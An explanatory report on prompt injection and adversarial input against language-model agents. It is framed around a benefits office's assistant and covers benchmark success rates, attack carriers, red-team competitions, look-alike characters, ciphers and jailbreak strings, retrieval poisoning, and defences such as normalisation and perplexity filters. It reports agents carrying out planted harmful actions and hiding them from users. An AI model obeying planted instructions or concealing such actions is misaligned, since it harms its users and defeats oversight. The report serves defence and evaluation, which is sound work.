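Database engines accept commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the benefits office has an ordinary web form that inserts a claimant's surname into a command for looking up a file. If the programmer was careless, someone can enter SQL in the surname box, and the engine will run it as part of the command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the engine a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The command's structure is already fixed by then, so the engine treats anything entered in the surname box as a value.

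David C reports that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, thanks to better defaults and methods. David C has also noticed that many security professionals with web experience assume a similar fix will be found for prompt injection, which can lead them to choose the wrong protections.

The argument against it rests on how the two technologies work. A database engine distinguishes commands from values, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can try to detect injected text, label the data, or train the model to give instructions priority, but each method tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects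 some risk to remain with a language model however carefully they build the system around it.

David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and limits the claim about boundaries to current models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, goes further and calls prevention "impossible in the general case". A commenter objected that the paper offered as proof was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might not mix trusted and untrusted text in one stream. The objection seems fair, because a limitation of today's models does not prove anything about every possible model, though it is enough to guide a buyer today.

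### Can a model learn which instructions to follow?

Developers can reply that a model doesn't need a built-in boundary if it learns to rank sources of instruction, following the developer and user and disregarding commands in a CV. Training of this kind seems to help a great deal. Schneier's post quotes results from an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026:

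| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

All of these models take their input as a sequence of tokens, yet the most exposed was about 22 times as easy to attack as the least exposed. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data therefore doesn't by itself determine how often attacks succeed. Models have also continued to improve. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it covers, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

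A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would produce at least one success about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The model probably resists nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fails easily in others. An average can therefore hide a task on which the model is weak, and an attacker who finds that task can keep using it.

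Even a very low attack success rate does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Single attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate applied to the benefits office, someone who sent it a thousand doctored letters could expect about two to work. A parameterised query would stop all thousand attempts at SQL injection, because its protection does not depend on how the attacker words the value.

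More training examples don't necessarily bring a model closer to that standard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it.

A more basic difficulty with ranking is that legitimate work often requires a model to follow text in the data. A user may ask an agent to complete a form according to the notes on its second page, or to install a program by following the supplier's instructions. A web agent has to respond to login pages and cookie notices. The user has given this material some authority, usually without saying how much. The model therefore can't ignore every command below a certain rank, and has to judge whether the user would want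 each one followed. Training can improve that judgement, but an attacker can write a request that resembles the legitimate ones.

David C's argument therefore still holds, despite this reply, as a claim about guarantees. It does not imply that all models are equally exposed or that choosing a better one is pointless.

### Comparing the carriers

Planted text can reach the model by many routes, which differ in who can write to them and how much a defender can see.

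| Carrier | Who can write to it | What a defender can inspect | What inspection can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The sender, and anyone who supplied or edited part of it | The file and the text that software extracts from it | Text that is invisible on the page but present in the extract |
| Web page | The site's owner, commenters and advertisers | The page as the agent received it | Content that changes between visits, and link destinations that a screenshot doesn't show |
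| Tool description | The tool's supplier, or whoever controls its server | The wording at installation and at each later connection | A change made after approval |
| Stored memory | The assistant, while it handles text from anyone | Saved entries, if the product displays them | The outside source of an entry that now looks like the assistant's own note |
| Image | Its creator, or anyone who controls part of the screen | The image in the form that the model receives | Faint text, or text that appears only after resizing |

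Documents can be harder to check than they look, because one case may contain several by different authors. Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) point out in *PIBench*, a test of agents that assess loan applications, that a single application may include structured data, a bank statement from the applicant, a free-text notes field and a record from an outside identity-checking service. A defender who scans only the bank statement would miss instructions hidden in the notes field. Attackers can also plant passages in a searchable document store, but these reach the model only if they rank highly enough for the software to retrieve them.

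A reputable owner does little to ensure that a web page is safe, because outsiders may control parts of it. Dziemian and colleagues built test pages for agents that use a screen, and put the planted text in advertisements, sidebars and other such places. The defender also needs a copy of what the agent saw, because the page may have changed by the time an investigator visits it.

Tool descriptions are riskier than they look because the model reads them to learn what each tool does, and so may treat them as guidance. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a harmless-looking tool changed its description after installation and redirected a separate messaging tool. Asking the user for permission offered no protection, because the user had approved the messaging tool before the description changed. Descriptions are short and easy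 to store, so software can compare each new version with the one that somebody reviewed.

Stored memory allows an attack to take effect long after the assistant reads the hostile text. An assistant might read a hostile page on Monday, save a note based on it, and act on the note in an unrelated conversation on Friday, when the log contains no text from an outsider. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four routes that separate research teams used against agents within ten days in July 2026, and attributes all four to the same flaw. Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey of more than thirty attack techniques, class memory poisoning as a compromise of the model, alongside hidden triggers planted in training. Memory poisoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the classification makes practical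 sense because deleting the original page does not remove the saved note. SmarterArticles describes similar persistence when attackers plant configuration files that an agent loads in every session.

Images are the material most likely to look different to a defender than to the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier demonstrations that used faint text in screenshots, and others in which instructions became visible only when software shrank the image. Someone who inspects the original at full size may see nothing wrong. They would need the resized copy, which many products do not keep.

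For the benefits office, stored memory would be the most awkward carrier of hidden instructions to add. The office can already keep every letter and the text extracted from it, and it has few tool descriptions to watch because its set of approved tools is fixed. But if the assistant began to save notes about claimants, staff would need to know which letter or enquiry each note came from.

### Large public competitions

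Several of the best measurements come from competitions in which members of the public try to hijack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 models, which worked as agents with simulated tools. More than 60,000 attacks, or roughly 3%, made an agent break its policies. This figure isn't a rate for indirect injection, because competitors could attack through the chat as well as through planted data.

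Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition on indirect injection alone, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved ordinary tools, such as email or home automation, 15 involved programming, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one fixed piece of outside data. In one scenario, the attacker planted text in a marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a notice about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

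In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer concealed what had happened. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in tool scenarios (4.82%), followed by screen use (3.13%) and programming (2.51%).

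The headline rates count only harmful actions that were also concealed, so they understate how often the models took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment test in roughly 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of harmful actions also passed the concealment test. It seems to have acted on planted instructions about four times as often as its headline rate implies, though usually in a way that an attentive user could have noticed. The rate of harmful actions matters more to an organisation whose agent works unattended, because nobody will read the final answer in time to intervene.

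Other features of the design tend to raise the measured success rates instead. Competitors could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would often have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off. In a small follow-up, 30% of previously successful attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

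For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the competitors showed no sign of running out of working attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A model's general ability correlated only weakly with the attack success rate ($r = -0.31$, not statistically significant), and its family and training seemed to matter more.

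The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore report an excellent score that is poor evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

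*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, lists further rounds of these competitions up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents in the form that customers use. The bounty should help address the problem that simulated tools in test environments may behave more simply than real ones.

### Visual injection, November 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested agents that browse the web for users. Some saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers copied pages from ten real websites and added pop-ups that resembled ordinary requests to sign in, pass a security check or accept notifications. Each pop-up led to a harmful result, such as downloading a malicious file or entering a password on the attacker's page, but the screenshot did not show where the button led.

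The researchers tested each defence on 180 pages for each type of agent, with three runs per page. With no defence, agents that received the list of page elements completed the harmful action in 89.3% of runs, and screenshot-only agents did so in 92.0%. Most defences made little difference, even against these fixed pages. The researchers then simulated an adaptive attack, in which another model revised each pop-up using feedback from the defence. Under this attack, the two types of agent completed the harmful action at average rates of 91.99% and 91.87%, respectively.

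The attacker's adaptation weakened the few defences that had worked by more than the averages suggest. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, had cut the rate of harmful actions to 15.9% for agents with the element list, but the rate rose to 80.6% after the attacker adapted. Its earlier success depended mainly on a measure of the image's visual complexity, which an attacker could change without altering the request.

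Training a detector on the attack pages reduced successful attacks on the fixed pages to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of comparable harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the other agents. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. It was also tested on the kind of page it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who adapts again.

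All the main tests used one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The attacks also transferred to two other open models, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%, but these figures shouldn't be read as estimates for the leading commercial agents. For other systems, the design of the attack matters more than these rates. Several of the same defences had stopped almost all attacks from an older set of pop-ups, which stated their harmful purpose openly. Those defences could recognise suspicious wording, but this attack used ordinary wording and the danger was in where the button led. The attack is similar to phishing, because a person might click the same button.

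### Why published rates disagree

Attack success rates against agents range from a fraction of one per cent to more than 90%, and differences between models explain only part of this. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, but these attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded even with extended reasoning on.

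Results from tests built around office work can look even worse. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), a benchmark from the AI safety company Alice, tested eight leading models in 147 adversarial scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Alice has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. Its result doesn't necessarily conflict with the rates below 1% reported elsewhere, because the share of scenarios in which an attack works is usually much higher than the share of individual attempts that work. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

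The type of attacker also matters. NIST, the US standards agency, describes early work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and recommends adaptive evaluations, because a system that blocks known attacks may still fail against new ones. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) took this approach, and people wrote attacks against ten models and five defences. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, which was a stricter condition than the one for automated attacks in the same paper. A lower success rate in the competition could therefore mean that the agent resisted the attack, or that it obeyed the attacker and left the user's task unfinished.

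When many conditions change at once, it is hard to tell what made one agent safer than another. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), based on a study of 14 models, proposes combining adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time. This could show, for instance, whether the same model is more likely to follow an instruction in a support ticket than in a web page, which a ranking of models by overall score cannot show.

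Buyers are still far from having figures like that for every supplier. A May 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had published injection results for tool use, programming, screen use and web browsing, and had shown how some of them changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score, for connections to outside services, based on known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

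## Recognising altered wording, characters and encodings

Input perturbation works by altering the form of the text, whereas fake pop-ups and planted sentences mislead a model through their meaning. Honest users also misspell words, switch languages and paste in odd characters, so a defence against input perturbation can easily block these users too.

### Adversarial examples in pictures

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely visible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In a well-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a network classifies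 a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change that a person would not notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on addition. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. If a sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum increases it by $\epsilon m n$. Suppose a picture has 150,000 colour values and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting each value by 0.007, the size used for the panda, makes no visible change to any single value but raises the sum by about 10, because all the shifts push it in the same direction.

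In general, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ that lies close to an ordinary input $x$,

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

and for which the model behaves differently. Here $d$ is a stated measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. For pictures, $d$ is often the largest change to any one colour value. A classifier behaves differently if it gives another label. For a language model, the relevant difference is a change in probabilities, such as a refusal becoming much less likely.

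In their paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the problem of altered inputs to image models as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models.

### Why closeness is harder to define for text

A character can't change by a tiny amount the way a colour value can, so nobody can spread an imperceptible change over every word of a document. The $\epsilon m n$ argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to text.

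*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes three ways to measure the distance between texts. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Neither takes meaning into account. Inserting one word turns "My claim was refused" into "My claim was not refused", which means the opposite. "They turned down my application" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares almost no words with it.

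Semantic distance tries to correct for this. A separate model $E$ turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between the two lists:

$$d_S(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\langle E(x), E(x') \rangle}{\lVert E(x) \rVert \, \lVert E(x') \rVert}.$$

The result depends on the choice of $E$, as Maloyan warns, and varies most between models in specialised fields. $E$ also takes tokens as input, so unusual characters may distort its measurements.

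Researchers can't assume that a small edit preserves a prompt's meaning, and if the edit changes the question, a different answer doesn't show a fault in the model. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool for altering test prompts. A separate language model compared 313 original and altered texts and judged that layout changes always preserved the meaning, but that changes to words, such as typos and synonyms, did so only 74% of the time.

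For jailbreaks, there is little purpose in limiting how far the altered input may differ from the original. Image attacks need such a limit because labelling an altered picture of a cat as a dog is a mistake only if the picture still shows a cat. But a forbidden answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound exists. An attacker typing into a chat window gains little from subtle changes, because people rarely inspect the prompt. Subtlety matters more when people will read the text, as with a hateful post written to evade a filter. The definition of input perturbation therefore sets no limit on distance and requires only that the meaning can still be recovered.

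### What one letter does to the tokens

The harmless sentence "When will you pay my claim?" looks the same on most screens if the "a" in "claim" is replaced with its Cyrillic lookalike. But a computer stores the Latin letter as U+0061 and the Cyrillic one as U+0430, and the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, works from the stored characters.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) explains that a common type of tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of adjacent symbols that occur most often in a large body of text. A frequent word can therefore get its own token. "Claim" spelled with a Cyrillic letter in the middle is too rare for that, so the tokeniser splits it into shorter pieces. The model then receives a token sequence that was rare or absent in its training data, although it may still infer the word from context.

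A model's behaviour can change even when the number of tokens stays the same. In Tran's examples, doubling a space lengthened the sequence and turned a correct answer to a science question into a wrong one. Swapping a word for one that people often confuse with it had the same effect on the answer without changing the token count. On each model tested, such swaps changed around fifty answers, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, so average accuracy barely moved and an assessor who compares only average scores would miss the instability.

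### Which weakness each change exploits

Altered input can exploit the way a tokeniser splits text, a lack of unusual input in safety training, or a filter that interprets text less well than the model it protects. Most alterations exploit more than one of these weaknesses.

| Change to the input | Tokenisation | Thin safety training | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and look-alike characters | Main weakness | Contributes if the training examples had clean spelling | Contributes, especially with keyword lists and small classifiers |
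| Encodings and ciphers | Minor | Important | Main weakness |
| Another language | Minor | Main weakness | Important if the filter works mainly in English |
| Text shown as a picture | Avoids the text tokeniser | Possible | Main weakness if the filter checks only typed text |
| Strings found by automated search | Minor | Main weakness | Minor, because simple filters often notice them |

Look-alike characters can badly disrupt a small classifier. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them on a detector of AI-written text. 13% of the texts escaped detection when one character in twenty was replaced, and 41% when one in five was. More replacements made no further difference. A safety classifier of similar design could have the same weakness, although this detector was not a safety filter. In a viewpoint on health care, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across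 the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that look-alikes may get dangerous medical questions past safeguards. The viewpoint illustrates the risk but does not measure it.

Encodings and ciphers mainly exploit the gap between what a filter can interpret and what the model can. Zychlinski and Kainan explain that filters often can't interpret encoded text that the model can process, partly because the two may have different training data. GPT-4's answers to encoded requests in 2023 showed that safety training can have a similar gap. Changing the language can also exploit such a gap. Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* that safeguards tend to work best in plain English and can miss requests in less common languages that the model understands.

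A theoretical result suggests that the gap between filter and model can't always be closed. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Assuming such puzzles exist, they prove that some models would follow harmful instructions locked inside innocent-looking prompts, and that no filter running much faster than the model could tell those prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses contrived models, as they acknowledge, so it does not show that filters fail on any particular product, but it does rule out a general guarantee from a filter that fast. Ordinary ciphers are easier to catch, because a filter can detect that a text looks strange without decoding it.

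A filter that checks only typed characters misses text in a picture unless the software extracts the words first. Accepting pictures also lets an attacker use the original method from image recognition, which is to make many tiny changes to colour values.

Automated search software tries many strings of tokens to find one that makes a model unlikely to refuse the request it is added to. The request stays readable, but the added string is usually gibberish. Searching over text is far harder than searching over images, because the software has to swap whole tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a leading method needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods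 do, often using role play or persuasion.

### How newer models fare

Results from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, but newer tests show that these weaknesses persist. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) tested two older open models with a well-known method that searches for strings to add to harmful requests, using 50 requests from each of two test sets. The method succeeded on 44% and 54% of requests with Llama 2 7B, and on 28% in both sets with Llama 3 8B. Adding a string to every question in a broad knowledge test lowered Llama 3's score only from 62.1% to 60.5%, so the strings did not simply confuse the model.

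These rates should not be applied to the leading commercial models of late 2026, which are much newer and often have filters around them. They also don't apply to every way of running the same model. When Llama 3 answered from an intermediate layer, a shortcut that saves computation, the attack succeeded on only 2% to 4% of requests. But the model was also much less capable in that mode, so it may have been worse at giving harmful answers as well as harder to attack.

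*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognised many look-alike characters and recovered the original text, but failed on some that people could read easily. The study used exam questions, so it is evidence about whether models can read altered text, not about whether they refuse requests. Even harmless changes reduced accuracy by up to 12% in a 2026 study by Romanou and others, cited by Tran, and a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

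A model whose output is stable on average can still be unsafe. Maloyan points out that a small shift in a model's output probabilities can make a rare answer many times more likely. If the probability of a forbidden answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the overall distribution hardly changes, but the answer is a thousand times as likely. A buyer should therefore ask for refusal tests on altered input, run with the exact model version and filters the product uses.

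### Normalising characters

The most direct defence against odd characters is to convert them to a standard form before any other processing. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines procedures for this. *Data interference* (2025) describes how these procedures combine or split equivalent sequences, so that an "é" stored as one character matches an "e" followed by a separate accent.

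These procedures do not turn a Cyrillic letter into its Latin look-alike, because Unicode treats the two as different characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a table of look-alikes. Its software also simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, removes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The developers got better results when they normalised text only while the detector was in use, because normalising the training text as well had removed the altered examples it could learn from.

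The conversion takes very little computation, but it can damage legitimate text. At the benefits office, applying a look-alike table to every message would garble an enquiry in Ukrainian. Stripping accents could turn one claimant's surname into another's, and removing invisible characters could cause spelling errors in languages such as Persian, which need some of them. A narrower rule would convert look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. The office should also keep the original text for its records and database searches.

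*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and normalised versions of a message and raising an alert if normalisation removed control or formatting characters. This catches characters that a reviewer would not see, but text pasted from web pages can contain them innocently, so an alert on every one would create a lot of work. The paper also advises testing that the filter and the model handle Unicode in the same way. Otherwise, the filter may approve one version of a message while the model acts on another.

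Normalisation does nothing about a cipher in ordinary letters, a change of language or a string of gibberish made from common characters.

### Flagging improbable text

Gibberish is improbable, and a language model can measure how improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a filter can calculate

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Specialists call this a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues tested one version that scored the whole prompt and another that scored it in short stretches, using five small open models. Together, the two versions missed almost none of the machine-searched strings. When the researchers made the search favour more probable text, some strings got through, but they were usually less effective as attacks.

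False alarms were the main problem. On average, the whole-prompt version flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, and the version that scored short stretches flagged about 9%. If the benefits office received 1,000 honest enquiries and one attack, and the filter flagged the attack, staff would still have to find it among roughly 60 to 90 false alarms. Grammatical mistakes raise the score, so people writing in a second language or in a hurry would probably trigger the filter more often. The filter would also miss a role-play jailbreak written in fluent language.

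Zychlinski and Kainan's method needs much less computation and is designed to detect encoded text. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. In their example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a simple cipher, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. Thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokeniser, separated plain from encoded prompts with at least 99% accuracy.

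That accuracy is for English prompts and five familiar encodings. Chinese and Arabic also produce few characters per token, so the method needs a second tokeniser to tell them from encoded text. Long reference numbers and pasted code might also cause false alarms. A single look-alike letter in a long message would hardly affect the average characters per token, though the filter can also check short stretches separately.

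When either filter flags a message, it is better to check it further than to reject it. The office could ask the enquirer to rephrase, or pass the enquiry to staff. Jain and colleagues likewise considered it untenable to drop one legitimate query in ten, but saw value in sending flagged prompts to other defences.

### Comparing answers across altered copies

Attack strings found by automated search often stop working when some of their characters are changed, and defenders can exploit this. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1% on the two models they examined. Their defence makes several copies of the whole prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A separate check classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an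 answer that matches the majority classification.

If each altered copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, then for an odd number of copies $N$ the majority is safe with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}.$$

With five copies, this comes to 94% when $\alpha = 0.8$ but 32% when $\alpha = 0.4$. Voting therefore makes matters worse if the attack usually survives the alterations. A persuasive story can remain persuasive despite a few typos, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes gave only moderate protection against such attacks.

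The same changes also make honest users' questions harder to answer. Robey and colleagues found a modest loss of ordinary performance. The later paper described this as a poor trade-off and proposed copies that change the wording but keep the meaning. False alarms in this defence are less visible than a blocked message, because an honest user may receive a worse answer instead.

Another approach is to send the unaltered prompt to several different models. Maloyan tested this on models that grade other models' answers, using an attack that searched over both tokens and wording. The attack succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma 3 4B alone, but in 19.3% against a committee of seven varied models. The improvement depended on the models having different weaknesses, so seven copies of one model would not give the same protection.

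All these comparisons multiply the computation needed for each answer, and they need care when the model can take actions. The benefits office's assistant must not send five emails because it processed five copies of one enquiry, and a copy with one altered digit in a claim number could retrieve a stranger's file. The office would have to finish the comparison before giving any copy access to the database or the email tool.

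## Protecting databases connected to the model

Screening the user's message does not check the text and records that the assistant retrieves afterwards. During retrieval, the assistant can pick up a false passage, run a database command the user is not authorized to run, or disclose private records to someone not entitled to see them. The user's message may look ordinary in every case.

### From a question to an answer

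Suppose the benefits office gives its assistant a searchable store of guidance from its own manuals and advice charities' websites. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the guidance into short passages. A program called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

When a claimant asks how much she may earn before her payments fall, an encoder turns her question $Q$ into a vector too, and the software compares it with the vector for each passage $T_i$. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, a study of attacks on such stores, write the score as

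$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are, for example by the angle between them. The software adds the $k$ highest-scoring passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them. In most of the study's tests, $k$ was five.

The score measures only how well a passage matches the question, so the office has to check separately whether the passage is true, who wrote it, and whether the enquirer may read it. It should apply permissions before the search, so that passages closed to the enquirer never reach the prompt. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can extract sensitive information from the vectors, so these need the same protection as the documents.

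Case records usually reach the model differently, because they are stored in tables and the assistant needs exact facts about one claim. The model writes an SQL query, the database engine runs it, and the software adds the result to the prompt for the model to write a reply. The model's query runs on the database before anyone has read it, and any text in the retrieved records goes back to the model.

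### False passages

PoisonedRAG showed how few false passages an attacker needs, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add texts to the database but could not read it or query the model. For each targeted question, the attacker picked a wrong answer and added five texts that supported it. With 2,681,468 genuine passages in the database, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. With about 21 million passages from Wikipedia, it did so for 94% to 100%, depending on the question set.

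The size of the store gave little protection because false passages only have to rank among the $k$ closest to one question and support the wrong answer well enough for the model to repeat it. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the false texts affected at most 0.4% of the answers, so an office that checked the assistant's answers to randomly chosen questions would probably not notice the attack.

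The study used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so its rates are a poor guide to current products. Even in that study, agents that searched in several steps were less vulnerable, and gave the attacker's answer to between 52% and 72% of targeted questions. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that a single false text per question can be enough for an attack to succeed.

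An attacker who wants the assistant to misstate the earnings limit could plant either a command to give the wrong figure or a passage that states the wrong figure as fact. A model that ignores every command in retrieved text would still repeat the false fact. Developers can't train this tendency away, because the purpose of retrieval is to let the model answer from retrieved statements.

Injected instructions and false information need different defences. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught most injected instructions with few false alarms, but a passage that only states a wrong figure contains no instruction to detect. Fact-checking the database may also miss an injected instruction, since it may make no factual claim. An assessor should therefore test the assistant with a planted instruction and, separately, with a plausible falsehood.

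### Filtering passages and checking their origin

Zou and colleagues tested several defenses against their own false texts. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 91–99% to 79–93%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the false texts all differed. A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, could catch most of the false texts only by also flagging a large share of the genuine ones, because the false texts were just as fluent.

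Retrieving more passages helped most. If the system retrieves $k$ passages and an attacker has planted $N$ texts for a question, the planted texts make up at most $N/k$ of what the model reads. With $N = 5$ and $k = 50$, that is 10%, and on one set of questions the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. But an attacker who can plant five texts can often plant more, and doing so raised the success rate again. Longer prompts also cost more to process.

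These tests date from 2024, so they don't show how often a current filter would fail. They do show that a filter looking for odd wording or repetition can't check whether a well-written sentence is true. The benefits office is better placed than most, because an authoritative text exists for many of its answers. It could require the assistant to take amounts and deadlines only from the current manual, and use the charities' pages for general explanation.

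Such a rule depends on provenance, a record of where each text came from and who has changed it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, studied a shopping chatbot whose product database an attacker had poisoned to produce toxic replies. The researchers read the replies themselves and judged that the attack succeeded on 78% or 84% of queries with GPT-3.5, depending on the version of the attack, and on 88% or 100% with GPT-4, the more capable model.

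Their defence uses digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. They proved that the defence provides both assurances and report that it detected attacks with high accuracy while keeping the chatbot useful. The signatures cover messages between the user and the model, so an office that wanted the same assurance for stored guidance would have to sign the guidance passages too.

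Even then, a signature would only show that a passage came from a particular charity and had not changed since. If the charity had forgotten to update its page, the signature on the outdated figure would still be valid. Knowing the source also means little if many people can edit its content. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Provenance is most useful when the office has already decided which sources it accepts for which questions, or when it learns that a source is compromised and has to find everything that came from it. Chen and colleagues' survey of research up to May 2026 still lists tracing data to its origin as a direction for future work.

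### Poisoned memory

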